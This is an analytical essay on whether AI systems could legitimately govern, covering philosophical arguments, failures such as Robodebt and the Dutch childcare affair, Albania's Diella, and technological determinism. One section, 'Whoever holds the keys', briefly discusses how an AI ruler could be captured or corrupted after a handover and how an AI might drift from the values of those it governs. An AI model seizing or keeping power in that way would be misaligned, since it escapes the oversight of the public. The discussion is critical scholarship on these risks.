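Some explanations do little to help people challenge power. Officials might tell the driver that he would pay nothing if his van were electric, but that wouldn't help him judge whether the tax is justified. If they published the AI's inner workings, he would need an expert to understand them. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that both approaches, which she calls counterfactuals and transparency, create new kinds of dependence. She thinks explanations should help the public scrutinise those in power.

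All these writers assume that opacity counts against an AI ruler. Volkov, answering Danaher's argument against algocracy, asks why it should. He accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their obligations to the public. For example, a minister who hides her reasons for a tax may deny a taxpayer a fair chance to appeal. On this account, she wrongs him by denying him that chance, and her secrecy matters because it lets her do so.

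Volkov then argues that algorithms don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. If an algorithm has no duty to give the driver an appeal, it can't violate that duty. The standards we use to condemn a secretive human government therefore apply to an algorithm with less force. Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need new arguments, not that algocracy is legitimate.

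The claim about opacity is persuasive, because few people feel wronged by not knowing how a barometer works. But it is doubtful that the old standards lose their force just because algorithms have no duties. The driver's right to appeal is a right against the state, and the state still has the matching duty after it installs a machine, just as a landlord who collects the rent by computer must still repair the roof. The voters and officials who put the AI in power would have to make sure that the driver could appeal.

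Volkov's argument is stronger if no person is behind the AI, since a storm that wrecks the driver's van doesn't violate his rights. But the driver owes the storm nothing, and if an AI is too unlike a person to have duties to citizens, it's hard to see how it could have a right to their obedience. The driver might still be wise to follow the AI's instructions, as he would be to heed a weather forecast. An AI that could reflect on morality, like the ones Adelstein wants, might well have duties, but then the usual objections to secretive rulers would apply to it too.

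### Whoever holds the keys

The AI's lack of self-interest could fail if it developed aims of its own or served somebody else's. Stone and Mittelstadt's account bears mainly on the second danger, because they treat legitimacy as a relation between people who exercise power through a system and people subject to it. When an American judge uses a company's risk score to decide whether to detain someone before trial, the company gains some of the state's power without authorisation. A system that only helps people use powers they already hold legitimately may need no new authorisation, but the firm that trained the driver's new ruler would have gained a great deal of power.

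One of Adelstein's readers similarly objected that companies and states can rewrite an AI's values in a way that nobody can rewrite a human official's. They could build a virtuous AI, wait until the public had handed over power, and then change it. Adelstein had answered that AIs under the sway of states or large corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that he didn't favour handing power to such AIs. That answer doesn't cover an AI that is virtuous when the public hands over power and that somebody corrupts later.

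The same reader thought that, given enough time, the chance of such a takeover would approach 100%. That is right if the yearly risk stays the same. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total never rises above about 18%. Adelstein's case therefore depends on security that keeps improving for as long as the AI governs. The reader also pointed out that whoever captured the AI would capture everything at once. People corrupt human governments too, but a bribed minister still faces courts and rival politicians.

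### How anyone would know it was right

If the AI governed no better than an average parliament, its supporters would lose their main reason for wanting it. But the driver would probably still have to pay the tax, provided the country had voted for the AI and could vote it out, because people owe taxes to mediocre governments too. So the AI's superior accuracy seems to matter more to whether a country should choose it than to whether the driver should obey it afterwards.

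It's also unclear what evidence could show that an AI governs better. Researchers can check the prediction of 400 fewer deaths by comparing the country with similar ones that have no such tax. But if 300,000 drivers each pay $600 a year, the total is $180 million, or $450,000 for each death prevented. A record of accurate predictions can't show whether that is a fair price or whether drivers should be the ones to pay it.

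Adelstein accepts part of this. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (Bentham's Bulldog), he says that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but he thinks it reasonably likely that AI could do philosophy well. People sometimes recognise a good argument without an answer to check it against, but an AI that was very good at arguing could also persuade them of a bad conclusion.

Another reader pointed out that Adelstein wants AIs that share human values but can also discover that those values are wrong. An AI that made such a discovery would no longer be aligned with the people it governed. Adelstein could say that people also value correcting their mistakes, as they did when they turned against slavery. But people saw that mistake for themselves, whereas under an AI ruler they might have to accept a new morality before they understood it.

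### What a people would miss

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, objects to rule by an AI even if it has all four advantages. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, alone or together, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it. The objection from equal standing may be one of those that don't apply, as Lechterman suggested.

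Donahue uses this result to look for a deeper fault in epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.

If a country argues about child labour for thirty years and then votes to ban it, its people have done something together that they can be proud of. If a governing AI had banned it at the start of those thirty years, children would have stopped working in the mills thirty years earlier. Individuals could still have been kind to the children, but the people as a whole would have had no part in the ban.

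Donahue and Slater both want the people to act for themselves, but their objections differ. Slater cares whether citizens are responsible for their laws, good or bad. A people that passed only cruel laws could be autonomous in Slater's sense but would have no moral achievement in Donahue's sense.

When many lives or serious injustices are at stake, Donahue's objection looks too weak to outweigh a large gain in welfare. The children in the mills would surely have preferred the AI's ban, and it seems wrong to ask them to wait so that their country can take pride in freeing them. The objection is stronger where the AI would do only slightly better than people, or where part of the value lies in who acts. An apology for a past war, for example, means more when the country itself decides to make it than when it lets an AI issue the statement.

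Under the objection, a people also needs only an adequate opportunity, so it wouldn't have to decide everything. It could let an AI set fuel taxes and still decide questions of war, punishment and citizenship itself. It is harder to say what happens to that opportunity over centuries. The first generation might count building a good ruler as its own achievement, but its grandchildren would only have inherited that ruler.

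### Delegates, advisers and rulers

The physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving every citizen a personal AI delegate. People would train their delegates by answering surveys and sharing data, and the delegates would negotiate with one another, write laws and approve them. Lechterman sees the appeal of a delegate that could represent someone's opinions on hundreds of subjects, whereas a vote for a candidate reduces them all to a yes or no. The proposal also seems to address Erman and Furendal's complaint about the agenda, since any citizen's concerns could enter the negotiations.

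Lechterman worries that making policy takes skills most citizens have no time to learn, and that people with more education and leisure might benefit more from their delegates. He also objects that the proposal neglects deliberation, through which people test and change their opinions. The driver's delegate might vote against the tax because he hates paying for fuel, although he could have changed his mind after hearing a doctor describe children with asthma. In his Interaksyon essay, Lechterman adds that the experts who design the delegates would become kingmakers. Citizens could probably authorise these experts only by voting for them, which would bring back representatives in another form.

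The writer Jamie Susskind has described a "data democracy", in which politicians would use data on citizens' travel, purchases and online activity to learn what the public wants. Lechterman replies that this behaviour can reveal people's vices more than their values. For example, someone who spends his evenings reading angry posts may not want the government to provide more of them.

Adelstein has discussed other forms a handover could take, including elected AI representatives and political rights for digital minds. An elected AI would keep the authorisation that Slater asks for. Giving votes to digital minds is riskier because, as one of Adelstein's readers warned, anyone able to copy them could create a majority.

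What Lechterman calls an algocracy would give an AI more power than Hidalgo's use of delegates or Susskind's use of data. The AI would judge for itself what justice requires and decide when citizens' preferences should count, so it could impose the fuel tax even if nearly everyone opposed it. Lechterman uses the idea to test defences of democracy and doesn't recommend it. An algocracy could meet Adelstein's conditions, but it would fail those set by Slater and by Erman and Furendal because it has no elections.

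Lechterman prefers AI that improves human judgement, such as the Habermas Machine. Erman and Furendal also allow a parliament to use AI to make better-informed decisions. For example, an AI adviser could calculate that a fuel tax would prevent 400 deaths and publish its reasoning, and members of parliament would decide whether preventing those deaths was worth charging each driver $600. Defenders of this arrangement should admit that members would sometimes reject good advice and that people would die as a result.

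Advisers can also become rulers, as Landru did. The politicians in Slater's story first followed its proposals because they were good, and the public turned against the one politician who didn't. A parliament could guard against this by publishing what happened each time it rejected the AI's advice, including when the parliament was right.

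## 2015 to 2026: governments that hand decisions to software

Philosophers imagine AI rulers that govern well. Governments have so far delegated decisions to software much simpler than advanced AI, with disastrous results in Australia and the Netherlands.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, makes fortnightly payments that shrink as a person earns more. In 2015 it began testing a program to find overpayments, and it extended the program nationwide in 2016. The program compared the income people declared to Centrelink with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If the figures differed and the person couldn't explain why, the program divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

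Suppose a hypothetical woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full $500. But the program averages her $26,000 over the whole year and assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight, which would entitle her to only $50. It bills her for the $450 difference in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a total of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

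Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, which became known as Robodebt, people had to find their own payslips from years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

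Several people could have stopped the scheme. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way would be unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and few people learned of his ruling because that level of the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. The government had already counted the expected savings in its budget, which gave ministers and senior officials a reason not to examine the scheme closely. The government stopped averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case.

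The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects the finding. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Taxpayers bore most of the financial cost, through A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement and another A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

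### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the software only chose whom to investigate. Parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the account later. From 2013 the tax office used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials had no information about why the model had selected a file.

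Much of the damage came from how the tax office then treated parents. If parents owed €1,000 of a €10,000 childcare bill and paid only €800, the office could demand back the entire €9,000 benefit. Officials also treated parents as fraudsters over missing signatures and other small errors, then refused them affordable repayment plans. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were victims, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000.

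In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax office and ministers. It also blamed parliament for passing a law with little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing demands until 2019. A more accurate risk model would have sent fewer innocent parents for investigation, but it would not have helped a parent who really had underpaid by €200.

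The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and returned to office. The data regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case against the tax office.

### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public contracts, to make them "100%" free of corruption. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's public services website, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission regularly criticises its public contracting. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued that technology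 has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals, whereas Albania is "a country of cousins".

The president's decrees appointed the new cabinet, which had 16 ministries according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, and made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", Diella. They did not make Diella a minister in the ordinary way, so when parliament met to approve the government on 18 September, Rama used his own speaking time to play a video of the avatar, as Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* describes. In the video, the avatar said that being called unconstitutional had "hurt" it. The video was recorded in advance, so someone in the government had presumably approved that line.

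The opposition Democratic Party objected that only real people can belong to a government and that an algorithm can't be held criminally liable. Thirty-nine of its deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the relevant parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provided for.

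A year after the announcement, there was little sign that Diella had any power over contracts. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, in El País, reports that Diella had no staff or budget of its own and that nobody had named a person who would be legally responsible for its decisions. It also cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found Diella's role in public tenders still unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the procurement agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that its managers had only just finished drafting the technical specifications. If so, Diella had very likely not awarded any contracts.

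By then prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. They suspect its managers of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and have charged its director. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. No court has convicted anyone, and the suspect tenders did not cover Diella's development, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

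Even an impartial program might have helped little in this case. In August 2025 a group of men seized the technology businessman Gerond Meçe, put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the same criminal group of organising the abduction. Software can compare bids without favouritism, but it can't consider bids that companies are too afraid to submit. It also relies on data from officials, and the officials who would have run Diella are under investigation.

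On 8 October 2026 Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the deputies' request by a majority and left the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reported. The court published its reasons a month later. It can review general rules, but it found that these provisions concerned only one person, the prime minister. It can settle disputes between branches of government, but only when the applicant's own powers are at stake, and it said the deputies' were not. It can also check whether someone is eligible to be a minister, but it held that Diella was a computer program without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, so the eligibility rules didn't apply.

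The deputies therefore lost partly because the court agreed with them that software can't be a minister. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Their position has some force, since the majority let the government keep using a title that the court says has no legal meaning.

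The judgment also sets limits that could matter more than the title. AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and responsibility always stays with the official or body that the law assigned to decide. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* lists further conditions, including a clear legal basis, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination, and the ability to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. These rules protect formal control, but they don't ensure that an official who signs off a ranking of 300 bids will have the time or knowledge to question it.

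The government has since described the project more modestly. At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama said the government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That November, the government presented a plan for centralised procurement in a video of the avatar. It said Diella's task was to "contribute" to changing public procurement, a much smaller role than awarding every contract. It also claimed more than three million exchanges with users and help with over 160,000 documents since January 2025, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. These are the government's own figures, and they measure help to users rather than procurement decisions.

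Bisha is suing for €1 million, saying she agreed to lend her image to the e-Albania assistant but not to a minister. The administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's main case to proceed.

### Laws drafted with a language model

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into law-making. The government planned to link federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, so that software could track the effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. It expected to make law-making up to 70% faster. Researchers who spoke to the Financial Times were divided. Rony Medaglia of Copenhagen Business School thought the Emirates wanted to turn AI into a kind of "co-legislator", while Vincent Straub of Oxford warned that AI models still produce made-up information and can't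 be trusted.

That June the country's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a "National AI System" would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and state companies. The rulers and ministers keep the power to reject what it proposes. But the public has little say in these decisions, because the Federal National Council, half of whose members are elected by a restricted electorate, can only advise on bills. Faster drafting also leaves people outside the government less time to notice a bad clause. The 70% target measures speed, so it can't show whether the laws will be better.

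A drafting tool can affect the content of a law, as happened in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The draft added a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and excused residents from paying their water bill if the city missed it. All 36 councillors voted for the law, and Rosário disclosed ChatGPT's role only after it had passed. The council's president first called this a dangerous precedent, then changed his mind.

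The councillors could have amended the law, and nobody has shown that they would have voted differently if they had known about the language model's role. But the deadline and the penalty were policy choices, and they entered the law because a language model suggested them and nobody objected. Rosário could at least read the whole text in a few minutes.

In April 2026 the New Statesman reported that text from a language model had entered a British act of parliament. Such text has the same legal force as any other, because an act's authority comes from parliament's votes and not from whoever drafted it. Ministers and civil servants have always written most of the words that members vote on. But members can ask a human drafter why a clause is worded as it is, whereas a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it produced the text. A minister can still give reasons for the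 clause, but only if someone in her department noticed it and thought it through.

### Advisers in Bulgaria and identities in Estonia

Bulgaria has given AI a more limited role. Ivan Vasilev, its minister for innovation and digital transformation, set up an informal advisory council made up only of AI systems and invited a humanoid robot called Robert to be its first member. The council will offer analyses, scenarios and questions on long-term subjects such as the labour market and education. It can't make decisions and doesn't replace the ministry's experts. The ministry contrasts this with Albania, and says that people still make all the decisions and are responsible for them.

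The ministry also claims that such advisers don't tire, lobby or keep quiet about awkward questions. The claim about lobbying is doubtful, because the company that trains each system influences what it recommends. The council can probably do little harm while it remains an experiment. But its advice will be hard to evaluate unless the ministry publishes it and says which recommendations it followed.

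Estonia, by contrast, is working on how to find out afterwards what an AI system did. *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026) reported in June that the government plans to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions. If an agent wrongly cancelled a man's parking permit, a record tied to its identity could show which agent did it and when. It wouldn't explain why, so the decision would still be opaque. The record would help him hold someone to account only if the government also linked each identity to a responsible person or office. Albania had no named person responsible for Diella.

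### Whether officials follow algorithms too readily

Bulgaria's arrangement and the Albanian court's conditions both rely on people to reject bad advice. Many fear that they won't, because people often trust a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Dutch participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should end. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the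 expert. The same was true of the 1,345 civil servants in a third experiment.

The second experiment did find another bias. People followed advice more often when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this bias. They took part soon after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made them more alert to discrimination. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

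These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to algorithms than to experts. They don't show that people rely on advice the right amount, because participants could have overtrusted the algorithm and the expert equally.

Studies of real decisions also give little support to the idea that officials simply obey software. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) studied a program that scores arrested people on their risk of missing court or committing another crime. They randomly chose whether the judge would see the score in each of 1,891 cases, and found that seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a tool's scores to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and a technical fault made some of those scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra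 Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were more likely to reject the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though this could require a supervisor's approval. Having the details of each call probably helped them.

Poland is the main contrary case. From 2014 its job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the digital rights group Panoptykon. The report attributes this partly to lack of time and fear of trouble with supervisors, which have little to do with trusting computers, though the program may also have usually been right. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis.

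The timing of advice matters too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had volunteers judge simulated criminal cases with the help of a system that was sometimes wrong. The volunteers were less accurate when they saw a wrong recommendation before judging than when they judged first. A benefits office could apply this result by having officials record a decision before they see the software's, but that would take more of their time, and offices usually buy such software to save time.

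Officials can resist bad advice when they have their own information and can safely disagree. Robodebt removed both conditions, because the agency no longer collected the payslips that would have shown the error. A study of single decisions can't show whether people would keep any real influence if AI did most of an institution's work.

### What people say about replacing politicians

Lechterman cites *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey from IE University in Spain in which 51% of Europeans supported giving some politicians' seats to AI. The researchers asked 2,769 people in eleven countries, including the United States and China, about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were opposed.

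The survey question combines two proposals, cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to AI, and the first is popular by itself. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters backed cutting their parliament from 945 members to 600, with no AI involved. Some of the 59% of Italians who said yes to the survey may have cared more about having fewer politicians than about giving seats to AI.

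In a German experiment from 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants rated the existing system, in which politicians decide alone, about as highly as a combination of politicians and AI for the quality of the process and its results, but they thought the existing system gave citizens more of a say. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

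In IE University's 2019 survey, only 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The 51% support found two years later was for giving an AI some seats in a parliament, which is a much smaller step, so the two figures don't show that support doubled.

Even a reliable majority in a poll would show approval rather than legitimacy. Respondents can say yes without learning who would build the AI, what its goals would be or how anyone could remove it. They accept no responsibility for the result, and their answers can't bind the people who said no. A referendum on a specific proposal would come closer to authorising it, though philosophers would disagree about whether that was enough to make it legitimate.

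Voters have had a few chances to choose something like an AI politician. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to let an AI system gather local opinion and guide his votes in parliament. He won 179 votes and came last. A few weeks later, Victor Miller won 327 of about 11,000 votes for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, after promising to let a chatbot make the decisions. Both were little-known candidates who would probably have lost anyway, so the results are weak evidence of how voters would treat an AI backed by a major party.

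## 1967 to 2026: whether technology or human choice decides social outcomes

Voters in Brighton and Cheyenne could reject candidates who promised to let AI decide for them. Most technologies spread without such a vote, including the tractor and the smartphone, which both changed how people live and work. If AI spreads the same way, people's conclusions about its right to plan or govern may not matter much.

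That worry is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. Determinists tend to claim that inventions come in a fixed order, that competition forces people to adopt them, and that they then fix the form society takes. Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For example, somebody was probably bound to invent the telephone in the 1870s, but that didn't determine who would run it. A private company came to run most American telephones, while the Post Office ran Britain's.

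### Heilbroner and the steam mill

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, asked how much of this was true.

Heilbroner believed that the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. As evidence, he noted that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that technology rarely leaps ahead. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. Inventions also need other industries to support them. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed large iron cylinders accurate enough to fit a piston, which took a metalworking industry that Hero's world didn't have. Heilbroner called his evidence suggestive but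 well short of proof.

Some inventions have to wait for others. But a country that can make accurate cylinders could use steam to drain mines, drive looms or power ships, and its stock of knowledge doesn't determine which it will do first. Heilbroner accepted that society influences where people apply technology. Manufacturers in France and England tried making goods from interchangeable parts before Americans did, but the method caught on only in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions.

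Heilbroner thought the pressure to adopt new machines belonged mainly to one period of history. In a market economy, each firm buys a machine if it is profitable, and nobody decides for society as a whole, so technology looks like an outside force. He concluded that determinism was a problem of "high capitalism and low socialism", when technical change was rapid and the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. On this account, determinism could become less true if governments got better at guiding technology.

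Heilbroner was most cautious about how far technology shapes the form of society. A steam-mill needs workers who arrive at the same place at the same time, and people to supervise them. But the Soviet Union had much the same factories as the capitalist countries, so he suggested that the steam-mill leads to industrial managers, whether or not the society is capitalist. He expected the computer to bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but couldn't say whether they would work for a capitalist or a commissar. This modest determinism is hard to dispute, but it leaves open who owns the factory and who can vote, which is mostly what people argue about in politics.

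### Designs that take sides

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that people also make political choices when they design machines or decide which to install. In the 1880s the McCormick reaper factory in Chicago bought moulding machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. Its owner was fighting the skilled moulders' union, and the machines let him replace its members with unskilled workers. He stopped using the machines after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union.

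A determinist could reply that competition eliminated the inferior machine, as the theory predicts. But the union didn't return once the machine was gone, so the effect of choosing it lasted much longer than the three years it was used.

Winner thought such effects could occur without a plot. Researchers at the University of California were only trying to make harvesting cheaper when they developed a mechanical tomato harvester, but the machine cost more than $50,000 and so suited large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. A public university could have spent some of the research money on a machine for small farms, though nobody knows whether those farms would then have survived.

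Winner accepted that determinism is partly right about a few technologies, which leave less room for choice. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command under any constitution.

AI probably leaves more room for human choice than the atomic bomb does. The hypothetical benefits office could run either its opaque system or the slightly less accurate list of published questions on the same computers. Officials would therefore have to choose between accuracy and a claimant's ability to challenge the result.

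### Who gained from the factories

Even when everyone adopts the same machines, who gains from them may differ. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubted that AI could make communism work, wrote *Power and Progress* (2023) with Simon Johnson. They argue that who gains depends on who has power and on institutions such as unions and parliaments.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticise the assumption that wages rise when firms become more productive, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". Suppose 100 workers sew 1,000 shirts a day and a new machine lets 20 workers sew the same number. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 50. But if the owner can't sell more than 1,000 shirts a day, he doesn't need a twenty-first worker and has little reason to raise anyone's pay. Wages are more likely to rise if the machine creates new work that needs people, or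 if the workers are strong enough to demand a share.

British workers waited a long time for their share of the gains from the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates how output and pay changed in two periods.

| Period | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | 90% | 123% |

If these estimates are right, the share of output that workers received fell by roughly a quarter in the first period (1.12 / 1.46 = 0.77) and recovered more than half of that loss in the second. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the recovery partly to railways and other industries that created new kinds of work, and partly to politics. Workers formed unions, more men got the vote, and parliament regulated the factories.

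The political part of this explanation doesn't fit the dates well, because most working men in the towns couldn't vote until 1867, when wages had already been rising for years. In Allen's own explanation, which doesn't depend on politics, early factories required so much capital that profits took a growing share of income. Owners reinvested those profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital for each worker. Both explanations may be partly right. Power probably mattered more to hours and safety, which parliament regulated directly, than to when wages began to rise.

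### Soviet and American computing

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar argument about computers. Soviet officials directed research at Zelenograd, an electronics centre the government built on the edge of Moscow. In Silicon Valley, engineers moved between start-ups, and many companies tried different ideas at once. American competition law also helped by pushing IBM to sell software separately from hardware and by breaking up the telephone company AT&T before the commercial internet took off.

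Frey claims that central bureaucracies are good at catching up with known technologies but bad at exploring new ones. He thinks this also explains Japan's record. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. Japanese firms were very good at refining products, but they fell behind when the advantage moved from hardware to software.

The comparison counts against the idea that technology determines the form of society, since the same invention led to two very different industries. But a determinist could also cite it, because the Soviet Union, whose institutions were poorly suited to computers, fell behind and eventually collapsed. It is hard to know how much computing contributed to this, because the country also faced a costly arms race and falling oil revenues. Taiwan is a difficult case for Frey, because its government helped found the chipmaker TSMC in 1987,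 and the company went on to make most of the world's most advanced chips.

Frey worries that AI is becoming too concentrated. In 2025 he put the Microsoft-OpenAI alliance's share of the commercial market for language models at about 70%, and Nvidia's share of the specialised chips at about 92%. He also argued that making models larger wouldn't be enough, because they had scored only about 5% on a reasoning test called ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on the first version, so that evidence is out of date. This kind of progress came from a few very large companies competing with one another, so Frey could still be right about what a monopoly would do.

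### Mechanize and its critics

The American start-up Mechanize takes a much stronger position than Heilbroner did. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, announced the company in April 2025 with the aim of automating all work, and *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the hostile reaction. That October, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compared humanity to a stream running into a valley, and argued that people can delay the stream with barriers but can't stop it.

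Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues point to simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had separately developed irrigation, currency, tax bureaucracies and standing armies.

They accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. They expect bans to fail when a technology offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can match. Britain once banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years. By this argument, a country that refused AI would fall far behind the rest.

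They also think AI will eventually replace workers instead of assisting them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no cleaners.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, answers Barnett and colleagues point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago replies that people could still have used wheelbarrows. If Barnett and colleagues answered that wheels are common in Mexico now, they would be defending only the claim that useful inventions spread eventually, which is much weaker than saying that societies develop the same technologies in roughly the same order.

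Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years while fossil fuels were cheaper, until solar and wind could compete. He overstates their success when he says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, since the world figure was about a third in 2024. But even if solar power was going to become cheap anyway, as a determinist would have to say, the timing affects how much carbon is emitted in the meantime, and those emissions are hard to reverse.

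He also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, Mechanize can say its advantages weren't large enough. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about human cloning, which they say would take decades to bring benefits. They could answer the objection by naming in advance which technologies nobody will be able to refuse. Their own test case, nuclear weapons, gives mixed results. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them now, and South Africa dismantled its own. Treaties and alliances didn't eliminate nuclear weapons, but they strongly influenced which countries have them.

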